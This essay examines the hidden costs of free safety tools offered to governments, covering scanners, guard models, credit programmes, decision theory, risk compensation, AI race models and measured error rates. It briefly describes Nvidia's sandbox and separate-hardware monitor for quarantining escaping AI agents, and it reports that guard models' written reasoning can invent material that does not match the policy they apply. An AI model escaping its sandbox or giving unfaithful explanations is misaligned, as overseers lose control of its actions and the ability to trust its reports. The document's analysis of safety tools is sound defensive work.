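# The hidden costs of free safety tools given to governments

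## What counts as a free safety tool, and who gives them to governments

Public bodies depend on software that criminals and hostile states try to break into, and a growing number also use AI systems that can give harmful or false answers. A safety tool is software that finds, measures, blocks or reports such hazards. Governments can get many of these tools for free. The donor may be a company, a nonprofit, a group of volunteers or another government. The adopter is the public body that installs the tool or relies on it.

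Free security software has existed for decades, but the offers grew much larger in 2026. In September of that year OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its security models, giving early priority to American water utilities and state and local governments. Such an offer looks hard to refuse because an adopter can stop using a tool that doesn't help and apparently lose nothing. How far that holds depends partly on what the donor provides, and "free" covers very different arrangements.

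### What the tools do

A vulnerability scanner looks for flaws an attacker could use to get into a system or damage it. A town's IT officer might run one on the web page where residents pay parking fines and learn that a stranger could use it to read other people's payments. Some newer scanners rely on AI models. One is OSS Scanner, which the AI company Anthropic launched on 8 October 2026 for open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, use and change under a public licence. Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that projects that sign up get periodic scans, with an account of each flaw, how someone could exploit it and how to fix it. Governments are not the scanner's direct customers, but they run a lot of open-source software.

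A guard model is an AI model that classifies another AI model's inputs or outputs as allowed or not allowed. If a city puts a chatbot on its housing page, a guard model can check each answer before the resident sees it and hold back any that contain a neighbour's phone number.

An AI evaluation framework is software for testing an AI model and scoring its answers. A benefits agency choosing between two chatbots, for example, could write three hundred questions with known answers and put them to both. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has offered a free framework called *Inspect* since 2024. According to its documentation, each evaluation has a dataset of questions and target answers, one or more "solvers" that put the questions to the model, and a "scorer" that compares the replies with the targets. The worked example uses short stories in which someone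 moves an object after another person has left the room, and the model must work out where a character will look for it. An AI model also marks the replies, because they are written in ordinary prose. The package includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

A monitoring service watches a system while it runs and alerts staff when something looks wrong. If a county's payroll server begins sending large files abroad at three in the morning, for example, the service might page whoever is on duty.

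### Dependencies, updates and credentials

Programmers almost always use ready-made packages for routine jobs, such as opening a web connection or reading a spreadsheet, and write only the new parts themselves. A package that a program needs to run is called a dependency. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, so one installation can bring in dozens of components by people the adopter has never heard of. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), released on 26 September, has 41 direct dependencies, not counting the packages those 41 need. With one short command, an installer program downloads them all from a public repository.

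Software also keeps changing after the adopter has chosen it. The Institute, which still labels Inspect a beta version, put out ten releases in September 2026 alone. It restricts which versions of some dependencies can be used, ruling out four versions of a package called click, presumably because they caused trouble. For others, including the widely used arithmetic package numpy, it sets no version, so a fresh installation will normally take the newest one that fits. Browsers and many antivirus products fetch their own updates, with nobody on the adopter's staff approving each one. This delivers repairs quickly, but an adopter who checked a tool carefully in March may be running rather different code by June.

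Safety tools may also need credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let a person or program into a system. Inspect contains no AI model of its own, so to test a commercial model, the user gets a key from the company that runs it, stores the key where Inspect can find it, and pays the company's charges for every question. (Models that run on the adopter's own machines don't need this.) Other safety tools need more access. A scanner has to read the source code, and a monitoring service has to see the logs and may need the power to disconnect a machine. Safety tools often have wider access than ordinary office software because they need to reach the systems they check.

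### Four forms of gift

Open-source code is the most durable kind of gift. Inspect is released under the MIT licence, so any government may copy it, alter it and keep using its copy indefinitely, even if the Institute stops supporting it. But the government must find its own computers, staff and access to models, and decide which tests matter. The licence also provides no warranty.

Nonprofit donors leave recipients with much the same work. ROOST (Robust Online Open Safety Tools) launched in Paris in 2025 with $27 million from backers including Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, to give online platforms free software for dealing with harmful content. Khan (2025), in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, supported the project but pointed out that each platform must still write and maintain its own content rules, and that smaller organisations may lack the expertise to adapt the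 tools. A public body that adopted them would be in the same position.

Sometimes only part of a system is free. On 28 September 2026, Nvidia released its Open Agent Safety Platform, which anyone, including governments, may use to control AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions by itself. One part is OpenShell, free, open-source software under the Apache 2.0 licence that runs an agent inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. According to Johnson (2026), in *As AI world debates security, NVIDIA releases open source tools for agents*, the operator decides which files, networks, tools and credentials the agent may use, and more than 100 organisations have committed to the platform. The other part is Sentry, a monitor that runs on separate hardware so that the agent cannot tamper with it. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026),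 Nvidia told reporters that Sentry can quarantine an escaping agent within milliseconds. Developers can extend OpenShell to Arm and Intel processors. But in the design that NVIDIA (2026) published, Sentry runs on the company's own BlueField-4 processors, so a government that wants the monitor needs Nvidia hardware.

A supplier can also offer a full product free for a limited time. The clearest examples are general AI assistants rather than safety tools, but a security product can come on the same terms. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the US federal government, announced that all three branches could have Anthropic's assistant Claude for a nominal $1 (GSA, 2025). Engadget's *Anthropic offers its Claude AI model to the federal government for $1* noted that the price held for one year. An adopter on such terms gets a finished product that the supplier maintains,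 but not the code or any right to the same price in year two.

A "free" tool can also be only partly free. Under an agreement that OpenAI and GSA announced on 10 September 2026, governments pay no licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, but they pay half price for what their staff use. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* extends these terms to state, local and tribal governments.

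Usage credits are a donor's promise to waive charges for its own product up to a set amount, usually for a limited time. OpenAI's $1 billion is mostly or entirely credits for Daybreak, a service for security staff whom OpenAI has vetted. One tier, Daybreak Blue, uses the company's ordinary models for common defensive work, while Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive jobs. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI says it wants users to use the $1 billion within six months, starting in the United States and prioritising water, electricity, state and local government, small banks, nonprofits and open-source projects.

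OpenAI describes the billion in one place as covering access, training, technical support and partnerships, and in another as covering access alone. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, calls it credit against OpenAI's own products, which seems the better reading. If so, the figure presumably reflects OpenAI's prices, and the company gives up the cost of running its models plus any sales it would otherwise have made. "Subsidised" is also a weaker word than "free", and OpenAI did not say in its announcement how much of an adopter's bill the subsidy covers. On *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, the company warns that it does not guarantee eligibility, funding, model access or a timeline. OpenAI also runs a separate programme that gives credits to open-source maintainers, whose benefits are non-transferable, have no cash value and expire if not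 activated in time. The terms for governments are unlikely to be much looser.

Anthropic made a smaller offer of credits to states in June 2026, and press accounts differ on what the credits covered. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that they paid for publicly available products (the model Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Security and Claude Code). It adds that Anthropic described the programme as distinct from Project Glasswing, through which selected researchers could use Mythos, the company's powerful security-capable model. The headline of GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) suggests instead that states would get to try Mythos, which Anthropic then restricted to selected organisations. The gap between what states were offered and Mythos may have narrowed since. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities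 of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, a later Mythos model was available inside Claude Security from 21 August.

Smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 each from a total of $15 million, enough for 150 full awards. GovTech reported that the cohort had a cap of 100 members, though Anthropic planned further cohorts over the summer. With credits, the adopter gets work done on the donor's machines and keeps the findings, but it doesn't get the software that produced them. It has no claim to more credits when they run out.

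Free staff time may be the most useful gift, since many adopters lack staff. Anthropic's June programme came with weekly training and support from its engineers. OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which passes warnings about attacks to thousands of American public bodies and helps them respond. The six-month pilot combines access to Daybreak with hands-on help in checking findings and coordinating repairs. OpenAI has not said how many organisations are in the initial group. Afterwards, the adopter keeps a working set-up and whatever its own people learned from watching, but not the engineers.

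Help of this sort can also come indirectly. Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, announced alongside OSS Scanner, provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to eleven firms, including CrowdStrike, Deloitte and Dragos. Those firms work on their customers' systems. Sabin reported that Anthropic did not say whether the firms get the models free or who pays for the computing. A water utility might therefore benefit from the program and still have to pay its security contractor.

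At the other extreme, OSS Scanner sends its findings to the software's maintainers without a human checking them, and Anthropic caps its liability at $1,000 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*). There is a reasonable case for skipping the review. It gets reports to maintainers sooner, and some had asked Anthropic for everything its models had found, reviewed or not (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*). But the maintainers then have to check the findings themselves.

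### Why governments accept

The obvious reason governments accept free tools is a lack of money. StateScoop reported Anthropic's offer in the context of cancelled federal support, including the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program and funding for MS-ISAC. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* reported that operators of essential services have long lacked the budget, staff and time to improve their defences.

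Cyberattacks are continuing, and AI makes them cheaper to mount. After a series of attacks on American water systems in 2026, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and technical help. Their teams used it to find and repair flaws. On 23 September OpenAI offered Daybreak to the government of Ukraine, whose national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025.

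A gift can also often start much sooner than a purchase, because a government that wants to buy software usually has to find money in a budget it fixed months earlier, write a specification, invite bids and sign a contract. OpenAI argues that there is a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders can use AI to close holes before attackers find them. An official who believes that will not want to wait a year for a tender. However, as Axios noted about the Daybreak offer, many utilities also need more people who understand the physical equipment they are defending, and credit does not supply them.

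### Why donors give

Donors mostly explain these gifts as a matter of public safety. Anthropic (2026) says that defenders have expertise but face severe resource shortages, and concedes that powerful models can also help attackers. This explanation has some substance beyond public relations. A company whose product makes break-ins easier has good reason to want the victims better defended, because the harm is real and the company would get some of the blame.

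Nvidia's reasons are openly tied to its business. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called safety the way the industry earns trust, and he opposes government mandates on AI unless they promote growth. In its technical account of the platform, Nvidia presented the work in the context of a debate over whether to slow the development of agents, and argued for faster safety engineering. A free containment system supports that argument, and Nvidia sells chips through the platform's hardware half. The UK AI Security Institute has nothing to sell. It presumably benefits when more people write tests in a format it can use and find bugs in its tool.

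AI companies often give free tools to governments at about the same time as they sell to them. California had joined Anthropic's credits programme by its launch in June 2026, and agreed a deal to buy Claude the same month. The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026) reported the deal on 29 June, while the federal government was treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) says that departments can buy Claude at a 50% discount, and that cities and counties get the same price along with free training and implementation support. OpenAI's half-price arrangement with GSA came a week after its Daybreak announcement, and OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants* announced similar terms for California on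 4 December. This doesn't prove that the credits were offered to win sales, since California may well have wanted Claude anyway, and a state already negotiating a purchase would be a natural early member of a free programme. But an official weighing a free offer should expect a sales conversation soon after it.

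## Why a free tool seems unable to do harm, and the conditions this requires

The best argument for accepting a free safety tool is that the adopter can always ignore it. If even one of its reports leads to a repair the adopter would otherwise have missed, the adopter has gained.

Leonard Savage, an American statistician who helped found modern decision theory, made the same argument about information in general. He reasoned that seeing the result of an experiment before making a decision cannot leave anyone worse off, because "the person is free to ignore the observation". Wheeler quotes the remark in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, then disputes how widely it applies.

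### The free-information theorem

Savage's argument has a short proof. The British statistician I. J. Good published the best-known version in 1967, in "On the Principle of Total Evidence". He wanted to explain why people should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), others had reached similar results earlier, including the philosopher Frank Ramsey, in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, in a 1931 paper.

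Good considered a person who must choose one of several acts without knowing which of several hypotheses is true. Write P(Hᵢ) for the probability of hypothesis i, and uᵢⱼ for how good the result is if the person chooses act j and hypothesis i is true. Someone who has to choose now takes the act with the best average result, which is worth

V₀ = maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

Now suppose the person can first look at a free test with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. After seeing result k, they take whichever act is best given that result. Before anyone knows how the test will come out, this plan is worth

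V₁ = Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

The inner sum, f(j,k), is the part of act j's average that comes from cases where the test gives result k, so summing it over all results gives act j's ordinary average. V₀ is therefore the largest total any single act can reach, maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k), while V₁ is Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k), which takes the best act separately for each result. For any act j and result k, f(j,k) is at most the best value available for that k. Summing over k shows that no single act's total can exceed V₁, so V₀ ≤ V₁.

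Without the test, a person must take the same act in every case. The test lets them choose a different act for each result, and they can still take the same act every time. V₁ is strictly larger than the value without the test unless some act is best whatever the test shows, so a tool that never changes anyone's decision has no value.

In the early 1950s, the American mathematician David Blackwell proved a related result for comparing two tools. Scanner A is at least as useful as scanner B to every adopter, whatever its costs and priorities, if and only if someone could reproduce B's reports by adding random errors to A's. Most pairs of real scanners will fail this test in both directions because each will catch things the other misses, so the better choice will depend on the adopter.

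### A worked example

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an intruder is already inside a town's payment system. If so, and the town leaves the system running, the breach will cost $100,000. Shutting the system down and rebuilding it costs $20,000 and prevents the breach. Without any tool, the town leaves the system running, because the expected loss of $10,000 is less than the $20,000 cost of rebuilding.

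A donor then offers a free monitoring tool. If an intruder is present, the tool raises an alarm 90% of the time, and if there is none it raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The town will get an alarm in 13.5% of cases, 9% with a real intruder and 4.5% without. After an alarm, the chance of an intruder is therefore two in three. Leaving the system running would cost 67 on average, so the town should shut it down. If there is no alarm, the chance of an intruder is only about 1.2%, and the town should carry on. Its expected loss is now

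0.135 × 20 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.7 + 1 = 3.7

The tool has cut the town's expected loss from 10 to 3.7, so it is worth 6.3 to the town. If accepting it causes other losses of more than 6.3, the town would have done better to refuse.

The gain depends heavily on how likely an intruder was to begin with. If the initial chance is 1% instead of 10%, the chance of an intruder after an alarm is only 15%. Leaving the system running then costs 15 on average, less than the 20 for a shutdown, so the town should leave it running even after an alarm. The tool is worth nothing but does no harm, consistent with the theorem. If the initial chance is 30%, the same tool is worth 10.9.

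### Five conditions

Good's result assumes that the cost of collecting and using the evidence is small enough to ignore. Wheeler notes that defenders of the principle explain apparent exceptions by pointing to a "hidden cost to learning". With a free safety tool, such a cost could arise in five places.

1. The tool costs nothing to run or to ignore. The work of installing it, updating it and checking its alarms breaks this condition. At $50 an hour, 126 hours of staff time would use up the whole gain in the example.
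2. The adopter judges the tool's reliability correctly. The calculation treated 90% and 5% as known facts, and a town that overrates its tool suffers from false assurance.
3. Installing the tool creates no new access and no new legal duty. A tool that holds credentials gives attackers another way in, and if this adds 6.3 percentage points to the chance of losing 100, the gain is gone. A written report of a flaw may also oblige the town to repair or disclose it.
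4. Nobody else changes their behaviour because the adopter has the tool. Staff, attackers, insurers and rivals may all do so.
5. The adopter can drop the tool freely. Switching costs break this condition, because a town that has rebuilt its routines around the tool can no longer go back to where it started.

The proof also assumes that the adopter has a single probability for each hypothesis. Few town officials could say whether the chance of an intruder is 1% or 30%. Wheeler gives the example of a ticket that pays 100 euros if Germany wins the next World Cup. He would pay up to 10 euros for it, but if he already owned it he would not sell it for less than 90, so his probability ranges from 10% to 90%. He argues that free information can harm even a lone decision-maker with a range like this. One reason is dilation, in which new evidence widens the range whatever that evidence turns out to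 be. It is hard to say how often this matters in practice, and the changes in other people's behaviour are probably a more common problem.

### When other people know you have the tool

Savage's argument works for a person deciding alone. Wheeler uses a game devised by the economist Martin Osborne to show how the argument can fail when a second person is involved. The game is abstract, but it fits a town negotiating with a repair contractor.

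A fault is equally likely to be in either half of the town's system, and neither the town nor the contractor knows which. The contractor can commit fully to the job or do the minimum. The town can offer a fair contract or one of two lopsided ones. Each lopsided contract shifts the cost to the contractor but benefits the town only if the fault is in a particular half. If the contractor commits, a fair contract gives each side 2. A lopsided one gives the contractor nothing and gives the town 3 if it guessed the right half and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.5. A town that doesn't know where the fault is therefore does best to offer the fair contract. The contractor can foresee this, so it commits.

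If the town now gets a free scanner that finds the fault, and the contractor knows this, the town can always pick the lopsided contract that pays. The contractor expects it to, so it does the minimum, which guarantees it 1 instead of nothing. The town then gets at most 1.5, so the free information leaves both sides worse off.

The town could still ignore the scan and offer a fair contract, but the contractor has no reason to believe that it will, and the contractor's belief causes the harm. When other people are involved, an adopter needs to be able to ignore the tool and to convince them that it is doing so.

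Information can also destroy insurance, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971. Suppose ten towns know that one of them has a fault that will cost it 100, but not which one. They can agree to share the loss and pay 10 each. If a free scan identifies the town before they sign, the other nine have no reason to include it. The scan still helps if that town can now repair the fault cheaply. But if the fault is in a water-plant controller that the town can't afford to replace for years, the scan doesn't prevent the loss and leaves the town to bear all of it.

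Attackers can also adapt, since anyone can download an open-source scanner and test their own software against it. Suppose they learn to avoid the tool in the payment example, and its catch rate falls from 90% to 50%. The town's expected loss with the tool rises from 3.7 to 6.9, and the tool is worth 3.1 instead of 6.3. Its value reaches zero at a catch rate of about 11%, at which point the town should ignore the alarms. Adaptation can eliminate the gain, but it can't make the town worse off than it was without the tool, provided that the town knows the new catch rate and attackers don't strike more often.

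### Risk compensation

The adopter's staff may also offset some of the safety improvement by taking more risks once they trust the new monitor. A technician may put off an update, or a manager may connect the payment system to more databases. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

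The evidence is disputed. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay, reports that studies of NASCAR racing find an especially strong effect, while many studies elsewhere, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's, find little or none. The essay gives two reasons not to dismiss the idea. First, drivers would obviously take more care if the law banned seat belts and every steering wheel had a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest. Second, people adjust slowly, so a study done soon after a safety measure arrives may miss the change. Even so, the essay concludes that compensation is usually only partial, which seems fair given that studies mostly find that safety measures do some good.

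In the payment example, the expected loss with the free tool is 1 + 27p, where p is the chance of an intruder. This is 3.7 when p is 10%, and it reaches 10, the expected loss without the tool, when p is one third. So compensation would have to make the town careless enough to more than triple the chance of an intruder before the town was worse off, even without counting the staff time saved. The same threshold applies if a finance office sees the free tool and cuts the rest of the security budget, which the essay calls crowding out because safety work falls instead of risky use rising.

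Compensation can be far larger where people were already holding back a lot. The essay shows this with a model of a single AI company, which also fits an agency deciding how much to entrust to a chatbot. In the model, S is the quality of the safety work, and C is how far the agency pushes the system, measured by the benefit if nothing goes wrong. The chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−C/S). The agency maximises that chance multiplied by (C + k), where k is how much worse the disaster is than having no chatbot.

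The agency's best choice is C = S − k once S is larger than k, and the chance of avoiding disaster is then e^(−(1 − k/S)). If k is positive, this chance falls as safety work improves. With k = 1, the chance is 100% when S is 1, because the agency doesn't use the chatbot at all. It is 61% when S is 2 and 41% when S is 10. Aircraft followed the same path at first. If planes crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes did, almost nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes in total.

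In this model, the agency's expected benefit, by its own estimate, rises at each step, from 1 to 1.2 to 4.1. The model is therefore consistent with Good's theorem, which concerns the value of a decision to the person who makes it, not safety as such. This distinction matters for a government because the agency gets the shorter queues, while residents may bear most of the harm if the chatbot gives out their medical details.

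The result depends on C having no upper limit. If the agency gets no further benefit from raising C above 4, the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 45% at S = 5, where C reaches that limit, then climbs to 90% by S = 40. Flying has such a limit, since passengers gain little from a recklessly fast flight, and improvements in aircraft have made each flight much safer. Racing drivers are far from their limit, because a little more speed often wins the race.

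A reader of the essay objected that large compensation requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that people give up a lot because of safety concerns, and that AI companies were not doing so. The author largely agreed about the present but thought this could change. Public bodies may already fit the model better than companies do. An agency that lets its chatbot answer questions about opening hours but not benefit claims, because it distrusts the answers, is giving up a lot. A free guard model could lead it to use the chatbot for those claims too.

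### Cheaper safety in a race

Competition can strengthen risk compensation, because a competitor who uses extra safety to go faster gains on one who doesn't. Unlike water utilities, national governments are racing each other, particularly over military uses of AI, and so are the companies that donate safety tools.

The political scientist Robert Trager and several co-authors have built a family of models of such races. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes one in which each competitor trades safety against performance. A safety breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer, but competitors respond by moving to higher performance, which can use up the whole gain. Competitors already at the "performance boundary", where going further would be prohibitively expensive, can't respond this way, so every safety improvement there reduces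 risk. Safety work may therefore do the most good among competitors who never cared much about safety, because they have no caution left to abandon.

In this model, total risk can end up higher than before the breakthrough, but only under two restrictive assumptions. The improvement must work at every level of performance, and the winner of the race must depend on performance through one particular formula. Modeling Cooperation considers such an increase highly unlikely in practice.

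A related model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, gives a less reassuring answer. Two states race to deploy a risky technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait and learn more. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by a smaller amount, which the paper calls enmity.

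They prove that when the two states are level, there can be a threshold for the risk of the most capable version, above which both states stick to the weaker version. Just below it, both switch to the most capable version, and the overall chance of disaster jumps. The proof requires the weaker version to have a low risk and a middling chance of success.

In the low-enmity example, the cost of losing is 0.3. The weaker version has a 5% risk of disaster per attempt and fails harmlessly half the time, while the most capable version fails harmlessly 5% of the time. Each state has a 25% chance per period of learning more. In a level race with these values, the states deploy the most capable version only if its risk of disaster per attempt is below about 21%. Above that threshold, the race ends in disaster about 9% of the time. Suppose researchers then cut the risk of the most capable version from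 25% to 15% and share the method with both sides. Both states deploy it, and the chance of disaster rises to about 16%. The risk per attempt has to fall to about 8% before the overall risk returns to 9%.

In this example, cheaper safety makes the world more dangerous if it brings the risk per attempt below 21% but leaves it above 8%. When one state is ahead, Stafford and colleagues find similar jumps at about 20%, where the leader stops waiting, and 17%, below which both sides always deploy their most capable version. They also find that a safety improvement is more likely to backfire between less hostile rivals, because they were holding back more.

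According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh found in a model of two firms that a low risk of disaster sustains perpetual racing, while a high risk rules it out. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people into a simplified race and, as its title indicates, linked unsafe choices to being behind. Neither paper tested the effect of giving the racers a free safety tool. The claim that such a gift can raise total risk still rests on theoretical models, which differ on how special the circumstances must be.

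Some gifts, such as half-price access to a general AI model, make both safety and performance cheaper, because an agency can spend the saving on testing its systems or on deploying more of them. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this case for competitors who buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. In the model, α measures how fast safety improves with the computing power spent on it, β does the same for performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Among identical competitors, cheaper computing lowers safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

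The reason is that if everyone scales up both kinds of spending by a factor c, the odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by c^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, doubling all spending multiplies the odds by about 0.7, so a 9% chance of disaster becomes about 12%. If θ is 0.5 instead, doubling improves the odds by about a fifth. Jensen and colleagues checked the condition by computer at many parameter values but did not prove it in general. They also found that a moderate subsidy to a single competitor often does harm, but a large enough one makes disaster very unlikely because that competitor can win without cutting corners.

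## False assurance from tools that catch only part of the problem

False assurance is more confidence in safety than a tool's real performance supports. Good's proof does not cover adopters who overrate a free tool in this way. The harm comes when staff read a clean result as proof that there is nothing to find, and someone then cuts an older check that now looks redundant.

Suppose the town with the payment system used to pay an outside firm $3,000 for an inspection that always finds an intruder if there is one. With a 10% chance of an intruder and a $20,000 rebuild whenever the firm finds one, the town's expected cost was $5,000. The town then gets the free monitoring tool and believes it catches 90% of intruders. That would bring the expected cost without an inspection down to $3,700, so the town cancels the contract. But if the tool catches only 50%, the expected cost is $6,900, which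 is $1,900 more than before the gift. When the tool raised no alarm, the town would think the chance of an intruder was 1.2%, when it was really 5.5%.

Cancelling was the right decision given what the town believed, and nobody in this example was careless. The harm came from the mistaken belief, whereas risk compensation can happen even when people judge the tool correctly.

It isn't clear how often public bodies drop a paid review because they have a free scanner, since few would announce it. But the shortage of money that makes a free tool attractive also puts pressure on them to cut paid reviews.

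### Adding a check and replacing one

Suppose an agency's software contains 100 flaws. Staff review finds 60 of them, and a free scanner finds 40. If the agency uses both, and the scanner is as likely to find a flaw the staff missed as any other flaw, it catches 16 of the staff's 40 misses and leaves 24. The scanner helps even though it finds fewer flaws than the staff. But if the agency replaces staff review with the scanner, 60 flaws remain, 20 more than before it received the tool.

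Once the agency has repaired the 40 flaws on the scanner's list, a second scan will find no flaws, whether 24 remain or 60.

The figure of 24 is right only if the scanner and the staff miss flaws independently, and often they don't. Both will probably notice that a server runs an outdated version of a common program, but both may miss a mistake in the refund rules that lets a resident claim the same refund twice, because noticing it requires knowing what the rules should be. If the staff would have found 36 of the scanner's 40 flaws anyway, the scanner adds only 4, and using both leaves 36 flaws undetected.

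Overlap also reduces how much staff review the agency can safely cut. The table shows how many of the 100 flaws remain under each arrangement. The third row assumes that the agency cuts staff review by a quarter, so the staff find 45 flaws instead of 60.

| Arrangement | Scanner and staff fail independently | Scanner mostly repeats the staff's finds |
|---|---|---|
| Staff review alone | 40 | 40 |
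| Full staff review plus scanner | 24 | 36 |
| Staff review cut by a quarter, plus scanner | 33 | 42 |
| Scanner alone | 60 | 60 |

If failures are independent, the agency can cut staff review by up to 44% before it is worse off than without the scanner. With the overlapping scanner, the limit is 17%. A manager who sees only that the tool found 40 flaws cannot tell which case applies.

### A web page with 143 known barriers

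Measuring what a scanner misses is hard because usually nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets standards for government websites, avoided this problem by creating the flaws itself. It tested tools that check accessibility (whether disabled people can use a page) rather than security, but the two kinds of tool work in a similar way. They scan a page and list faults, such as an image with no text description for a blind person's software to read aloud.

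*What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage* (2017) describes a test of ten automated checkers on a page built with 143 accessibility barriers in 19 categories. Nine of the checkers were free and the tenth had a free trial. The best checker found 37% of the barriers when only errors and warnings were counted. When prompts for a person to look more closely were also counted, a different checker did best, with 41%. Google's popular checker found 17%. Forty-two of the barriers (29%), including links distinguished from ordinary text only by colour, were missed by all ten checkers.

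That last figure is good evidence that the checkers share blind spots. If all ten had been as weak as Google's and had failed independently, together they would have missed about 16% (0.83 to the tenth power). Most of the real tools were better than that, yet together they still missed 29%. An agency that combines free scanners should therefore expect much less extra coverage than the number of scanners suggests.

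GDS later extended the audit, and the April 2018 results, *How do automated accessibility checkers compare?*, covered 13 tools and 142 barriers. The best tool fully detected 40% of the barriers and the worst 13%. The top two, SortSite and Tenon, charged after a free trial, and the best free tool found 31%. A free tool called FAE detected 28% by itself and flagged another 22% for a person to check, so an agency that ignored those flags would have missed nearly half of the barriers FAE could help it find.

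The method had critics. Jared Smith of WebAIM, the organisation behind WAVE, one of the checkers tested, agreed that automated tools are limited but objected that many of the barriers have little or no effect on users. A commenter on the GDS post pointed out that a tool tuned to avoid false alarms will miss more barriers, so simply counting the barriers found puts it at a disadvantage. Another thought the results overstated how well the tools work, because the page had no date pickers or custom form controls, which cause many serious problems on real sites and which tools handle badly. He feared that the figures would give some people "an unjustified level of confidence".

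These results are old, and checkers have changed. Deque, the company that makes the aXe checker, reported in 2021 that automated tests had found about 57% of the issues in its audits of real pages. aXe found 29% of the issues on the GDS page. Deque has an interest in a high figure, and it counted every instance of an issue, so a common mistake that a tool detects easily, such as pale grey text, can add hundreds to the total. But real pages do contain many common mistakes, so the share for an ordinary government site may well be closer to Deque's figure than to GDS's. Even at Deque's figure, the tool would miss about four in ten issues.

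### Free guard models and their published error rates

When a city's guard model makes an error, a resident sees something they shouldn't or doesn't get an answer they should have gotten. In October 2025, OpenAI released two guard models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, for anyone to download, use and modify. It developed them partly with ROOST.

Older guard models learn from thousands of labelled examples, and changing the rules means retraining them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes newer models that read a written policy together with the content and reason about whether the content breaks it. A city could write the rule "do not reveal a tenant's contact details" and edit it the next day without retraining the model. This suits a public body that has its own rules but no labelled examples.

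OpenAI's free safety models had modest accuracy when they had to judge each text against several policies at once. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model got every policy right for 46.3% of texts and the smaller for 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, the tool OpenAI uses internally. One mistake fails the whole text, so accuracy on each policy could be much higher. OpenAI did not say how many policies each text was judged against. If there were five, and mistakes were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each, and if there were ten, about 93%.

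OpenAI reported F1 scores on two public sets of messages. An F1 score combines the share of harmful messages a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The larger model scored 82.9% on one set and 79.3% on the other. A score of 79.3% could come from a model that misses about a third of harmful messages and never raises a false alarm, or from one that catches every harmful message but is wrong in about a third of its alarms. A town deciding whether to stop reading chatbot transcripts needs to know the miss rate, which it can't get from the F1 score alone.

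In Meta's own tests, published in April 2025, its free Llama Guard 4 model caught 69% of harmful messages in English and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. In other languages it caught only 43% of harmful messages. Suppose a city's housing chatbot handles 10,000 messages in English, of which 100 are harmful. If the same rates held, the model would catch 69 of them, miss 31 and wrongly flag about 1,090 harmless messages, adding to the backlog that staff have to check.

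Differences in performance between languages matter for governments, which must serve all their residents. OpenAI's only multilingual test of its guard models used general-knowledge questions and, as the company acknowledges, did not measure how well the models classify content. At its highest effort setting, the larger model scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. If classification follows the same pattern, a guard model that works well in a city's English-language trial may work much less well for some residents who use other languages.

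OpenAI also disclosed that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than its models on complex risks, and that its models can be too slow and expensive to run on everything. It warned that a model's written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't match the policy the model is applying. An official who checks a verdict by reading the explanation may therefore be checking it against a rule the city never wrote.

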